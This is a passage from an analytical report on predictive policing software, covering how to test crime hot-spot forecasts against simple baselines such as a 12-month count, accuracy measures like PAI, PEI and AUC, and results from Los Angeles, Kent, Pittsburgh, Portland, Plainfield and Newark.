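The PredPol model's list of boxes changed slowly. In Southwest Division, the only part of Los Angeles for which Mohler and colleagues report this, 97% of a given day's boxes were on the list the next day, 75% after 15 days, and 62% after 30 days. Interpolating between the first two figures gives about 88% after a week, so two or three of the 20 boxes would have changed. At 31 minutes per box, a commander who used last week's list would have sent about 75 minutes of the roughly ten hours of daily patrol to boxes no longer on the current list.

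The analysts' boxes changed far more, with only 27% recurring the next day and 3% after 30 days. Randomly chosen boxes would also change every day, so change is useful only if the new boxes are where crime happens next. The analysts had largely followed the latest crimes, and their boxes contained fewer of the later crimes than the model's did.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues found similar stability when they tested their models on three years of past data from Pittsburgh, flagging 1% of the city each week. With the moving average, 70% of the selections were cells it flagged every week. A neural network that forecast ordinary crime counts varied more, but 44% of its selections were cells it flagged in more than three-quarters of the weeks. But with the version that forecast rises above the average, fewer than 4% of the selections were cells it flagged in more than a quarter of the weeks.

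The same contrast appeared in the trial. Over the year, the temporary hot spots covered 9.0% of the city and the chronic ones 1.8%, although there were equal numbers of each at any one time. The chronic list did change somewhat. Because the trial alternated patrols between two halves of each police zone, a fixed list would have covered about 0.5% of the city rather than 1.8%.

The wide spread of the temporary hot spots is weak evidence that violent crime moves around this much, because the researchers designed that model to detect change. They also wanted to distribute patrols more evenly across the city, and accepted some loss of accuracy to do so. Some of the movement on HunchLab's Philadelphia maps was also deliberate. The software selected partly at random among high-scoring cells because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same places was boring.

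Shreveport gave up on weekly forecasts within the first month of its trial. Hot spots in one month tended to be hot spots in the next, and the weekly estimates were too uncertain to rely on. RAND's researchers saw officers look at new maps and say they already knew where the hot spots were. The officers wanted recent information. From the third month, analysts updated the maps every day with the latest crimes, suspicious-activity calls, street interviews and patrols, which came straight from police records and needed no forecasting model.

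Moews's study, posted in December 2025, covers a much longer period. It cites earlier research in which hot spots persisted for more than a decade on 5% of street segments. Moews drew the Chicago hot spots from all 22 years of data combined, so their boundaries were fixed, but the mix of crimes within them could change. During the pandemic in 2020, theft's share of crime in the downtown hot spot fell sharply and burglary's share rose. A 12-month average would have been slow to reflect this shift. But shocks on this scale are rare, and yearly figures can't show whether crime moves enough from one week to the next to justify new patrol plans.

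The evidence suggests that most places on a good list stay the same for weeks. A monthly list, with recent crimes marked on it each day, may therefore give a force most of the benefit of a weekly forecast. Any advantage of a weekly model would have to come from the few places that change.

### Why the forecast comes too late for the roster

Los Angeles ran its forecast at 4 a.m. for shifts that began at 6 a.m., which left enough time to print a map but not to change who was working that day.

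The police could run the model earlier, but then they would lose most of the short-term information. In the example above, the boost from a crime falls to 25% of its original size after two weeks and to 6% after four. If a force publishes its roster four weeks ahead, a forecast made in time would consist almost entirely of background rates, much like a count of last year's crimes.

Overtime can add officers after the roster is published, and Shreveport used it to patrol the flagged cells. RAND found that these overtime hours fell from 1,316 in July 2012 to 410 in September. Officers were on leave, ill or injured, and some preferred other overtime jobs. Analysts kept producing the maps, but too few officers were available to patrol the flagged cells.

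## How to test a forecast against simple baselines

A police force can test a forecast before it changes any patrols. An analyst picks a past date, runs the software on only the data available then to select cells for the following week, and counts how many of that week's crimes fell inside them. The analyst repeats this for many weeks and for several simpler methods. The key measure is how many more crimes the software's cells contain than cells chosen by a simple count of past crimes, because the count costs almost nothing.

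### Replaying past weeks

The force should fix the number of flagged cells before the test, based on its patrol hours. If it wants officers to spend 15 minutes in each cell on each of the week's 21 shifts, and it has about 260 uncommitted hours a week, it can cover about 50 cells. Fitzpatrick and colleagues put the practical limit for most departments at 1% to 3% of a city. White and Hunt (2022), in *Measuring How Relatively "Good" a Hot-spot Map Is*, note that departments typically use area as a stand-in for patrol resources, which is reasonable if the cells are the same size.

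If the flagged area isn't fixed, a model can raise its hit rate by flagging more of the map. *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting* (2025) reports that a neural network beat three baseline models mainly on recall (the hit rate) but had weak precision, the share of flagged cells where a crime occurred. Such results are hard to judge unless every method flags the same number of cells.

Cohen and Gorr describe the standard test for monthly forecasts, which also works for weekly ones. The analyst picks a past date, such as the end of December 1995, fits every method to the data up to then, and uses each to forecast January. The analyst then records each method's error against January's actual crimes, moves the date forward a month, and repeats the process until the data run out. In Pittsburgh, Fitzpatrick and colleagues used two years of records to choose each method's settings and then forecast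 every week of the next three years, refitting the models to the latest two years of data as they went.

An analyst also has to choose the forecast's settings using only earlier data. Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues (2018) describe their entry to a 2017 forecasting competition in Portland, Oregon, in *Scalable high-resolution forecasting of sparse spatiotemporal events with kernel methods*. For one-week forecasts of car theft and burglary, more than 40% of the combinations of settings they tried scored zero on past data. If an analyst tries hundreds of combinations on the test weeks and reports the best score, that score is therefore partly luck. The competition prevented this by collecting all forecasts by 28 February for periods that began on 1 March. A force testing forecasts on old weeks should also use the records as they stood at the time. For example, a forecast made on Monday could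 not have used a Friday burglary that an officer entered into the system on Tuesday.

Every method should use the same grid, because moving the cell boundaries changes which crimes count as hits. In *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts*, Mohler and Porter built a method that chose the size and angle of its grid to get the highest score. Flaxman and colleagues found that rotating or reshaping the cells usually improved their scores only slightly, but a slight improvement can matter because many models beat a simple count by only a small margin.

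The forecast and the baseline should also be tested on the same weeks, and on plenty of them. Chainey, Tompson and Uhlig (2008), in *The Utility of Hotspot Mapping for Predicting Spatial Patterns of Crime*, first tested their maps from 1 January. Because people's routines are unusual around Christmas and New Year, they added a second test from an ordinary Thursday in March.

### Three baselines

The most important baseline is the 12-month moving average, since any analyst can produce it and it finds chronic hot spots well. The force should also test a kernel density map, to see whether smoothing helps, and its current map, to see what would change if it switched to the forecast.

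Kernel density mapping is a strong baseline. Chainey and colleagues compared four common kinds of hot spot map in the London boroughs of Camden and Islington, and kernel density maps consistently did best. But *Exploring Violent and Property Crime Geographically* concludes that the extra complexity may not be necessary and that a simple count may be enough. A police force can check this for its own area by including both in the test.

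The kernel density map needs a sensible cell size and bandwidth. Chainey and colleagues used the defaults of a mapping add-on, as most analysts do. For a year of street crime, the defaults were 49-metre cells and a 245-metre bandwidth. For one day of data, they were 2-metre cells and a 10-metre bandwidth, which amounts to forecasting that the next robbery will happen almost exactly where an earlier one did.

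Flaxman and colleagues found that a kernel density map with conventional fixed settings scored lower than their full model in 18 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the most complex part of the full model lowered its score by only 0.05. Much of the advantage therefore came from tuning the settings and weighting recent periods separately, which an analyst can also do with a simple map. If a vendor compares a carefully tuned model with a kernel density map on default settings, the difference may mostly reflect the tuning.

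If a new forecast beats a force's current map, the force has a good reason to change maps, but not necessarily to buy software. Mohler and colleagues found that the analysts in Los Angeles and Kent did not significantly outperform a simple count of crimes from the past seven days. If a force's current map is that weak, a 12-month count might improve on it as much as a commercial model would.

### Why a count of the last few days is too weak

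A 3-day or 7-day count contains too few crimes to distinguish a high-risk street from an unlucky one. Suppose a city has 10,000 cells and 200 crimes a week. Fifty cells are chronic hot spots that average 0.26 crimes each a week, or 13 in total, and the other 187 fall at random across the remaining 9,950 cells. For simplicity, assume these risks never change and no crime leads to another.

In a typical week, about 11 of the 50 hot spots have at least one crime, and so do about 185 ordinary cells. Nearly all of these cells have exactly one, so a 7-day count cannot separate the hot spots from the ordinary cells. An analyst who picks the 50 cells with the highest counts and breaks ties at random will find about four of the real hot spots, and the 50 cells will contain about two crimes the next week. Over 12 months, a hot spot averages 13.5 crimes and an ordinary cell about one. An analyst who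 uses 12-month counts will find about 49 of the 50 hot spots, and the chosen cells will contain nearly 13 crimes a week.

In this city, any model that uses a year of crimes will look more than six times as accurate as a 7-day count, even if it has no other advantage. Short counts do better in real cities, because one burglary often leads to another nearby. Even so, in the Southwest Division of Los Angeles, a 3-day count captured only 1.8% of crimes in 1.3% of the area, little better than choosing cells at random. Mohler and colleagues compared PredPol's model, which used 365 days of crimes, with 3-day and 7-day counts. The comparison doesn't show how much of the model's advantage came from treating crimes like aftershocks and how much came from using more days of data.

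Cohen and Gorr call the latest period's count a good "straw man" because nobody should use a method that cannot beat it. A count from one short period is therefore useful for rejecting bad models, but beating it is only weak evidence that a model is good.

### Four measures and one example

Suppose the risks in the same city now change from week to week, so that there is a pattern for a model to detect. The force flags 50 cells, or 0.5% of the city. Over a long test, the model captures an average of 14 crimes a week and the 12-month moving average captures 13. In hindsight, the 50 cells with the most crimes in a typical week held 60.

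Hit rate = n / N

PAI = (n / N) / (a / A)

PEI = n / n*

Hit rate per flagged cell = flagged cells with a crime / all flagged cells

Here n is the number of crimes in the flagged cells, N is the number in the whole city, a is the flagged area, and A is the city's area. PAI is the predictive accuracy index, and PEI is the prediction efficiency index. In the PEI, n* is the most crimes that any set of cells with the same total area could have captured.

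| | Model | 12-month moving average |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes captured per week | 14 | 13 |
| Hit rate | 7% | 6.5% |
| PAI | 14 | 13 |
| PEI | 23% | 22% |
| Flagged cells with a crime, per week | at most 28% | at most 26% |
| Flagged cells with a crime, per shift | about 1.3% | about 1.2% |

Chainey and colleagues introduced the PAI because a force could reach a hit rate of 100% by flagging the whole city. The software's PAI of 14 is well above the 1 expected from random choice, but only one point above the moving average's 13.

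When every method flags the same total area, the hit rate, PAI and PEI rank the methods in the same order in any given week, because each divides n by a number that is the same for every method. The PAI becomes misleading when the areas differ in size. Joshi, D'Ath and colleagues (2020), in *Considerations for developing predictive models of crime*, give an example in which one model flags the best 1% of a city and captures 10% of crimes, for a PAI of 10. Another flags the best 3% and captures 27%, for a PAI of 9. The second model scores lower even though it found the same hot spot and two more good ones. Joshi and colleagues propose a version of the index that penalises flagging too little, but a force that has already fixed the size of its flagged area doesn't need it.

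A force that doesn't know its exact patrol hours can repeat the test with 25 and 100 cells. *A Spatio-Temporal Kernel Density Estimation Framework for Predictive Crime Hotspot Mapping* (2020) plots the PAI over a wide range of area sizes. If one method performs best throughout the range the force could patrol, the exact number of cells matters little.

PAI values from different places are not comparable. Adding 10,000 cells of empty farmland to the example would double the model's PAI to 28 without changing the forecast. Mohler and colleagues reported a PAI of 85 for PredPol's model in Maidstone, a Kent division that covers 393 square kilometres, and 3.5 in Southwest Division, which covers 34 square kilometres. They attribute such differences partly to the size of the areas and recommend comparing methods within one area.

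White and Hunt, who call this version of the index PEI*, find n* by ranking the cells by actual crimes per unit of area and adding cells from the top until their total area equals the flagged area. If only part of the last cell fits, they count the same fraction of its crimes. If all cells have the same area, the analyst adds up the 50 highest counts.

When crimes are rare, the PEI is a poor guide to how much a forecast could improve. A PEI of 23% does not mean that a better model could find the other 77%. In the city with fixed risks, the 50 cells with the most crimes in a typical week would hold about 53 crimes, mostly because some ordinary cells happened to have one. Someone who knew every cell's true risk could still expect to capture only 13, for a PEI of about 25%.

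Analysts also need to agree on what counts as a hit. *Public decision support for low population density areas* (2019) defines the hit rate as the share of cells with crime that the model flagged, so three thefts in one cell count once. Mohler and colleagues counted every crime that fell strictly inside a box. Some researchers also count near misses. That may be fair if officers patrol the surrounding streets, but the PAI should then use the larger area, because a cell and its eight neighbours cover nine times the area of the cell alone.

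### Why overall accuracy and AUC mislead

Overall accuracy is the share of all cells that a method labels correctly. In the example, at most 200 of the 10,000 cells have a crime in a given week, so a blank map that flags nothing is at least 98% accurate. The model corrects at most 14 of the blank map's mistakes and adds at least 36 new ones by flagging cells where no crime occurs. It is therefore less accurate than the blank map, although it is far more useful to a sergeant.

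The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen cell with a crime above a randomly chosen cell without one. It covers the whole ranking, but the force patrols only the top 0.5% of cells. Suppose half of the city is woodland and water with no crime, and a map ranks the built-up cells above the empty ones but in random order. Its AUC would be about 0.75, but its top 50 cells would capture only about two of the 200 crimes.

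The AUC also barely reflects differences that matter. If the model moves one cell with a crime from 60th place to 40th, it captures 14 crimes instead of 13, but the AUC rises by only about 0.00001. Fitzpatrick and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting the share of crime captured against the share of the city patrolled, and measuring the area under the curve only up to 1% of the city.

### How many weeks the test needs

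A gain of one extra crime a week could easily be due to chance. Suppose the model and the moving average share 40 of their 50 cells. Crimes in those cells count for both and cancel out. The model's other ten cells capture an average of 2.5 crimes a week, and the moving average's other ten capture 1.5. If these crimes occur independently, the weekly difference has a standard deviation of √(2.5 + 1.5) = 2, twice the gain. The force would need about 31 weeks of forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. If the model and the moving average shared no cells, it would need about four years.

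Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting how much the scores vary as well as their average. They also describe the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a suitable way to compare two methods period by period. An analyst who compares many models should set a stricter significance threshold, because with enough models one is likely to appear better by chance.

### From captured crimes to prevented crimes

A captured crime is one that happened in a flagged cell, and the forecast is only useful if a patrol would have prevented it. If patrols prevent a share s of the crimes in the cells they visit, switching from the baseline to the model prevents

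52 × (n_model − n_baseline) × s

more crimes a year. With one extra crime captured each week and 20% prevention, that is 52 × 1 × 0.2, or about ten. The 20% is an assumption. In the Pittsburgh trial, patrolled hot spots had about 25% less serious violence than comparable ones, which would make it 13.

Patrolling the cells the model selects would prevent about 146 crimes a year, compared with about 135 for the cells the moving average selects. A vendor who credits the software with all 146 overstates its contribution by a factor of 14.

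The formula assumes that patrols work equally well in both sets of cells, and a small difference can reverse the result. If patrols prevent 20% of crimes in the moving average's cells but 18% in the model's, they prevent 2.6 crimes a week with the moving average and 2.5 with the model, even though the model's list is more accurate. An accuracy test cannot detect this because it does not measure the effect of patrols.

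Officers will hardly ever witness the crimes they are supposed to prevent. With 14 crimes spread over 50 flagged cells and 21 shifts, a cell has a crime on about one shift in 75. A 15-minute visit covers 1/32 of an eight-hour shift, so about one visit in 2,400 would coincide with a crime. The patrols have to work mainly by deterring people, and repeatedly finding no crime is not evidence that the forecast is wrong.

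### Patrols distort the score

If officers follow a forecast and their patrols prevent some of the predicted crimes, the forecast looks less accurate. In the earlier example of two lists with 40 cells in common, if patrols prevented 20% of crimes in the model's cells, the model would capture 11.2 crimes a week and the moving average 10.7, which is half the model's original lead. If patrols prevented 40%, the model would have no lead.

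In Southwest Division, Mohler and colleagues found that PredPol's model captured 4.7% of crimes on days when officers did not have its map and 3.9% on days when they did. Successful patrols would produce such a drop, but the difference is about eight crimes in a thousand and could easily be due to chance.

Patrols can also make a forecast look better than it is. Officers patrolling a cell may find drug possession and other offences that nobody would have reported. If they record three of these a week in the flagged cells, the model appears to capture 17 crimes instead of 14. The extra records also feed into later forecasts. A force can limit both problems by training and scoring its forecasts only on crimes that the public reports.

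One distortion lowers the score and the other raises it, so a force cannot correct for them by assuming its result is too high or too low. It can avoid most of the distortion with a silent test, in which the software makes its forecasts as usual but neither officers nor their commanders see them. The analyst saves each list before the week starts, waits until late reports have come in, and then counts the hits.

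Mohler and colleagues ran silent tests in two ways. In Kent, officers received neither the model's boxes nor the analyst's during the 58-day test, so the researchers could score both methods on the same crimes. In Southwest Division, officers received one of the two maps each day, chosen at random, and the researchers scored each method only on days when officers had the other map. This was fair on average, but scoring the methods on different crimes added noise. The Kent design is better where a force can manage without its usual map for a while.

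If officers keep using the current map during the test, the crimes they prevent won't count as correct predictions for that map. Testing on past weeks has a similar problem, because officers tend to know the chronic hot spots and may already have been patrolling them. That would lower the moving average's score and favour a model that picks less familiar places. Hiding a list of hot spots from officers doesn't stop ordinary patrols there either. In Pittsburgh, hot spots that the researchers kept from the police still received 1.9 proactive patrols a week, compared with 12.9 for those the police knew about.

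A silent test cannot score a forecast on crimes that nobody reports. If victims in one district are half as likely to report a theft as victims elsewhere, the model and the moving average will both tend to rank that district's cells too low. The test will not count this as an error, because the unreported thefts are also missing from the results.

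## How forecasting models have performed against simple baselines

The most useful comparison for a police force tests a 12-month crime count against more elaborate models in the same weeks and cells. Fitzpatrick and colleagues made this comparison in Pittsburgh to choose the models for their patrol trial. They tested ten methods of forecasting serious violence one week ahead, using cells 500 feet on a side, across three years of past data. The 12-month count, a moving average, did best when the flagged areas covered up to 3% of the city, which is about the most that police can patrol.

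The result may even understate the count's lead, since officers may already have been patrolling the chronic hot spots that it picks.

### Why the aftershock model came last

A self-exciting model, the type PredPol used, scored lowest of the ten. This is surprising because such a model can include a count of past crimes as a special case. In the version used in Los Angeles, setting θ (the number of further crimes each crime triggers) to zero leaves only the background rate, which the software estimates from the past year's crimes. Mohler and colleagues call chronic hot spot mapping a sub-model of theirs. A self-exciting model that performs worse than a count has therefore probably given recent crimes too much weight.

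This mistake is easy to make with rare crimes. Suppose one cell had six violent crimes spread over the past year, the last of them months ago. Another had only two, one three days ago and one ten days ago. The first has a background rate of 6/365, or 0.016 crimes a day, and the second has 0.005. If the boost from a crime fades over ten days on average, the second cell ranks higher whenever θ is above roughly 0.1. Its forecast is 0.028 crimes a day if θ is 0.2, but 0.011 if θ is 0.05.

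So the order of the list depends on a number the software estimates from very little data. Pittsburgh had about 28 of these crimes a week across some 7,200 cells, and few occurred soon after another in the same cell. Burglary and theft are more common, and PredPol's developers reported their best results for those crimes.

### The silent tests in Kent and Los Angeles

Mohler and colleagues ran their silent tests in 2012 and 2013, mostly on property crime. The table shows the share of crimes that fell inside a map's 20 boxes per 12-hour shift when officers did not have that map.

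| | Maidstone, Kent | Sevenoaks, Kent | Southwest, Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of area flagged | 0.11% | 0.12% | 1.32% |
| PredPol's model | 9.8% | 6.8% | 4.7% |
| Police analyst | 6.8% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| 7-day count | 6.2% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| 3-day count | 2.9% | 3.0% | 1.8% |

The model captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts, but its lead was modest in absolute terms, at one extra crime every three to five days in each division. Over 58 days, the model captured 60 crimes in Maidstone and the analyst 42, while in Sevenoaks the model captured 39 and the analyst 23. In Southwest Division, the model captured 46 crimes in 117 days, and the analyst captured 20 in a different 117 days.

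The published p-values are one-sided, and not all of them match the counts. Two-sided tests on the counts give about 0.06 for Maidstone, 0.04 for Sevenoaks and 0.002 for Southwest, so the model's lead in Maidstone is not quite significant at the usual 5% level. But the model led in all three areas, and it also led when Los Angeles officers did have the maps, capturing 4.2% of crimes across three divisions, compared with 2.2% for the analysts.

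The analysts' forecasts were a weak baseline. In Foothill, another Los Angeles division, 19% of the analyst's boxes covered cells that had no crime during the trial. The Kent analyst did better by placing boxes near the homes and workplaces of prolific offenders, but captured only slightly more crime than a 7-day count.

The tables don't include a 12-month count. The model beat the 7-day count by a factor of 1.6 in Maidstone and Southwest and about 2 in Sevenoaks, but it used a full year of data, which could explain the entire lead. The model's list of boxes changed slowly, which supports this explanation, because a ranking based mostly on the background rate would also change slowly.

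Mohler and colleagues argue that their approach also beats longer-term maps, citing an earlier test on past data in which a related model outperformed maps of chronic homicide hot spots. The Pittsburgh result contradicts this for serious violence as a whole. They could easily have compared their model with a 12-month count over the same weeks in Kent and Los Angeles, which would have shown whether the model's advantage held for burglary and theft.

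The seven researchers also had an interest in the outcome. Two had co-founded PredPol, three sat on its advisory board, and two worked for the police forces that ran the tests. They chose what to compare the model with, though their interest doesn't make the counts wrong.

### The 2017 forecasting challenge

An open competition avoids some of this problem because competitors choose their own methods and an outsider scores the forecasts. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, held one in Portland, Oregon. According to Amstat News (2018), the Portland police supplied five years of calls for service, and entrants could add other data. They forecast burglary, street crime, car theft and all calls combined over periods from one week to three months. Each forecast had to cover between 0.25 and 0.75 square miles of a 148-square-mile area, or 0.17% to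 0.5% of it.

The institute named winners on both the PAI and the PEI* for each crime type and period, for a total of 40 prizes per class of entrant. Three teams won 26 of the 40 prizes for large businesses.

| Prizes won | 1 week | 2 weeks | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Kernel Glitches | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| PASDA | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| CodiLime | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

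CodiLime used the simplest of these methods. *Crime forecasting minority report realized* describes its entry as a kernel density map that gave older crimes less weight and adjusted for the season. An algorithm set the strength of each adjustment by testing it on the most recent period in the past data. Five of CodiLime's eight prizes were for forecasts two or three months ahead, and only one was for a one-week forecast.

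Flaxman and colleagues, competing as Team Kernel Glitches, used a more complex model that combined smoothed maps of several past periods with a flexible statistical surface. Seven of the team's nine prizes were for forecasts covering one or two weeks. The team reported that its model had the greatest advantage on rare crimes over short periods, where it beat both kernel density maps and self-exciting models. This is the best evidence from the challenge that a complex model can help with weekly forecasts.

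The teams' rankings also depended on which score each had tuned its model for. PASDA chose the size and angle of its grid to maximize the PAI, and won all nine of its prizes on that score. Flaxman and colleagues tuned their model for the PEI, and won seven of their nine prizes on the PEI*. Both teams forecast the same crimes in the same city over the same weeks, so a police force that compares the models only by their wins is partly comparing which score each was tuned for.

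Luck mattered a great deal at the shortest horizon. At least eight small businesses tied on the PEI* for one-week burglary forecasts, and four students tied on both scores for one week and again for two. The tied forecasts may all have captured no burglaries, since Portland had few in a week and the flagged area was tiny.

The institute's list gives names without scores, and it has no entry for a plain 12-month count. It shows that a well-tuned kernel density map could compete with the best, but not by how much any winner beat a method an analyst could set up in an afternoon.

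### What an AUC of 0.90 means for a patrol

*Event-level prediction of urban crime reveals a signature of enforcement bias in US cities* (Rotaru, Huang and colleagues, 2022) forecast crime in Chicago a week ahead in cells about 1,000 feet across. The model had an average AUC of about 0.90, which news reports often turned into "90% accuracy". But AUC measures how well a model ranks cases with a crime above cases without one. An AUC of 0.90 does not mean that nine out of ten predicted crimes occurred, or that the model predicted nine out of ten of the crimes that did occur.

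Two forecasts with an AUC of 0.90 can also differ widely in how many crimes they would help a patrol reach. Suppose two maps rank the cells of a city, and only a small share of cells have a crime in a given week. The first map spreads those cells randomly across the top 20% of its ranking. The second places half of them in the top 1% and spreads the other half evenly between 1% and 38%. Both maps have an AUC of about 0.90. A force that patrols the top 1% of cells would cover 5% of the cells with crime using the first map and 50% using the second.

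The Chicago figure is consistent with either kind of map. To decide whether to use such a model, a commander would need to know what share of crimes occurred in the model's top 1% to 3% of cells, and what share occurred in the same percentage of cells ranked by a 12-month count.

### Why almost no Plainfield prediction came true

At the other extreme, The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) found a success rate below half a percent. Reporters checked 23,631 predictions that Geolitica, PredPol's successor, made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the right type in the right place during the right shift.

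The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes the method. The reporters had found the predictions on an unsecured server, and the police gave them crime reports and patrol records. The reporters left out the 129 predictions where an officer had visited the box during the shift, so that a patrol that prevented a crime would not count as a failed forecast. They also enlarged the boxes from 500 to 600 feet, which favoured the software.

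| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes matched by a prediction | 20 | 8 |
| Success rate per prediction | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Plainfield was close to a perfect silent test. Police officials said they had never used the software to direct patrols and that the few recorded visits were coincidences. Geolitica's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who claimed to have trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes, but a police captain told The Markup that the department had used the software rarely, if at all.

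Geolitica did not reply to the findings or to repeated requests for comment. SoundThinking, which was taking over Geolitica's customers, said it had not bought the prediction code and so had not considered its accuracy. The closest thing to a defence is in a 2019 thesis by the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, whose department was also a customer. She wrote that when her department complained, Geolitica warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

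In Plainfield, the software issued 80 predictions a day, while the city had 336 crimes of the predicted types in 297 days, or about one a day. Even if every one of those crimes had matched a prediction, only about 1.4% of the predictions would have been correct, or somewhat more if several overlapping boxes matched the same crime. The low success rate is a good reason not to send an officer to a box expecting a crime, but it mostly reflects how many boxes the software flagged.

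The share of crimes captured is more informative. The software matched 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%. The Markup describes its performance as slightly better than throwing darts at a map. For robbery and assault, the margin can be roughly estimated. The software issued an average of 19 boxes a day for these crimes, each lasting one shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes, so about nine were active at any moment. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so nine of the enlarged boxes make up about 2% of the city, and random boxes would have caught about 2% of robberies and assaults. The software caught 14%, about seven times as many.

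For burglary, about 16 forecast boxes were active at any moment, covering 3.4% of the city. Eight burglaries, or 7% of the total, occurred inside active boxes, compared with about four expected by chance. With counts this small, the difference is weak evidence that the software forecasts burglary better than chance.

Random boxes are also a very low standard, because they would fall on parks and quiet residential streets as often as on the main shopping street, and no sergeant would assign patrols that way. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported crime over 14 years took place on 4.5% of the blocks. If crime in Plainfield is similarly concentrated, a list of last year's worst blocks would also do several times better than random boxes. The software would look impressive if such a list had caught only 5% of the robberies and assaults, but police would have been better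 off with the list if it had caught 20%. The Markup's analysis doesn't include this comparison.

Anyone could run part of this comparison using the code and data in The Markup's public repository, *investigation geolitica plainfield*. However, the newsroom's crime reports begin only in late February 2018, when the predictions also begin. A baseline that counts past crimes would therefore start with no history and build it up during the test, while Geolitica could draw on older records. A fair comparison would also need the police's reports for 2017.

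### Whether newer models have changed the picture

All of these forecasts except the Chicago one date from before 2021, and machine learning has improved considerably since. Two recent papers test newer methods on small cells. *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting*, the mobility study from September 2025, covers Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia. It uses a neural network designed to predict the next frame of a video. Each "frame" is a grid of the city with 39 layers of data, including recent crimes, visits to shops and other places estimated from mobile phones, and census figures. *From Data to Action*, by Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana (2026), is a benchmark in Newark, New Jersey.

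| | *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting* | Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana |
|---|---|---|
| Cell size | 0.2 km² (about 450 m on a side) | 300 m on a side |
| Horizon | 12 hours | One month |
| Simpler methods tested | Logistic regression, random forest (many decision trees combined), an older type of neural network | Moving average, kernel density, short scoring rules |
| Result | Recall above 65%, against less than 30% for logistic regression and random forest | Kernel density competitive with the best models, moving average further behind |

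Much of the gain in the 2025 study comes from flagging more of the city. The new network found more than twice as many cells with crime as the logistic regression did, at similar precision, so it must have flagged more than twice as many cells. The network is still somewhat better, since precision usually falls as a method flags more cells.

The flagged area was also far too big to patrol. Chicago had about 3,000 cells and, in an average 12-hour period, about 74 crimes of the five types studied. Fewer than 8% of the cells the network flagged had crime, so to catch 65% of the cells with crime, it would have had to flag about 600 cells, a fifth of the city.

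Precision rises to about 50% if a crime in a neighbouring cell also counts as a hit. But a cell and its eight neighbours cover 1.8 square kilometres, and a randomly placed block of that size in Chicago would have a crime in about one in five 12-hour periods. An officer can walk from one cell to the next in five to eight minutes, according to the study, so near misses are somewhat useful for responding to a crime. They are less useful for deterring one, because the officer has to be visible where the offender is.

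The study does not include a moving average, kernel density map or self-exciting model. According to the study, a fair comparison with self-exciting models would have required redesigning the network further. All of its models, simple and complex, forecast from at most 14 days of past crimes. A 12-month count would have used 26 times as many days and might have outperformed all of them in the worst few percent of cells.

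Adding the phone data to a model that already had 14 days of crimes and the census figures raised a combined score for recall and precision by only about 1.5% to 2.3%. This is a relative gain, like raising precision from 7.8% to 8%. Census data helped more in most cases. They barely change from month to month, so they may have partly substituted for the long crime history that the model lacked.

The Newark study includes the simple methods, and its results seem to conflict with Pittsburgh's. The moving average did worse than XGBoost, a widely used method based on boosted decision trees, while kernel density came close to it. The likely reason is that Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana prefer to judge models by how well they rank the whole map. Robbery occurred in only about 4% of their cell-months, so many cells must have had no recent robberies. A moving average gives all of these cells a score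 of zero and cannot rank them. A kernel density map can, because each cell's score also reflects nearby crimes. The ties greatly lower the moving average's score for the whole city, but they hardly matter to a force that patrols only the top-ranked cells.

Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana warn against scoring models only on their highest-ranked cells, because performance can look artificially good there. That is sound advice for their main audience, community organisers planning programmes across a city, but a patrol commander who can staff only 50 cells needs to know how well the model does in its top 50. For aggravated assault and homicide, the Newark models identified 85% to 92% of the cells with crime, but their overall accuracy was only 65% to 73%. Most of the errors must therefore have been false alarms, and the models must have flagged more than a quarter of the city.

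The Newark test may also overstate the accuracy of the models that learn from many kinds of data. The study split its records into 31,565 cell-months for training and 7,891 for testing. These numbers have no common factor, so the test set can't consist of whole months for a fixed set of cells. It was probably a random fifth of the records. If so, the models were trained on data from later months than some of those they were tested on, and a real forecast wouldn't have that data.

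Even with that possible advantage, the more complex models performed only slightly better. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana limited some models to ten components, such as ten rules that fit on one page. For aggravated assault and homicide, the weakest of these limited models had an AUC about four percentage points below the best model's.

Some evidence favors machine learning. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana cite a 2021 comparison in which Wheeler and Steenbeek found that a random forest had a higher PAI than a kernel density map, so machine learning can do better on a measure that matters to patrols. The two recent papers don't show that it does so for a weekly forecast of the 1% to 3% of a city that police can patrol. A force considering a new model would still have to test it against a 12-month count using its own records.

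## Field trials of patrols directed by forecasts

Accuracy tests count the crimes that occur in flagged cells, while a field trial sends officers to those cells and measures whether crime falls. The conclusions it can support depend on its comparator, the policing that researchers compare with the forecast-led patrols. If both groups get similar patrol hours and differ only in the maps they receive, the trial tests the forecast. If one group gets a forecast and extra patrols while the other carries on as usual, any fall in crime may come entirely from the extra patrols, and sending them to the blocks with the most crime last year might have worked just as well.

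Two of the main randomized trials are of each kind.

| | Shreveport, 2012 | Los Angeles, 2011–2013 | Philadelphia, 2015–2016 | Pittsburgh, 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units randomized | Six districts | 510 days | 20 districts | Halves of six police zones, switching weekly |
| Comparator | Overtime patrols aimed at recent clusters of crime | Patrols using an analyst's map | Ordinary policing | Ordinary policing |
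| What the trial mainly tests | The forecast | The forecast | Extra patrol | Extra patrol |

### Forecast maps against ordinary crime maps

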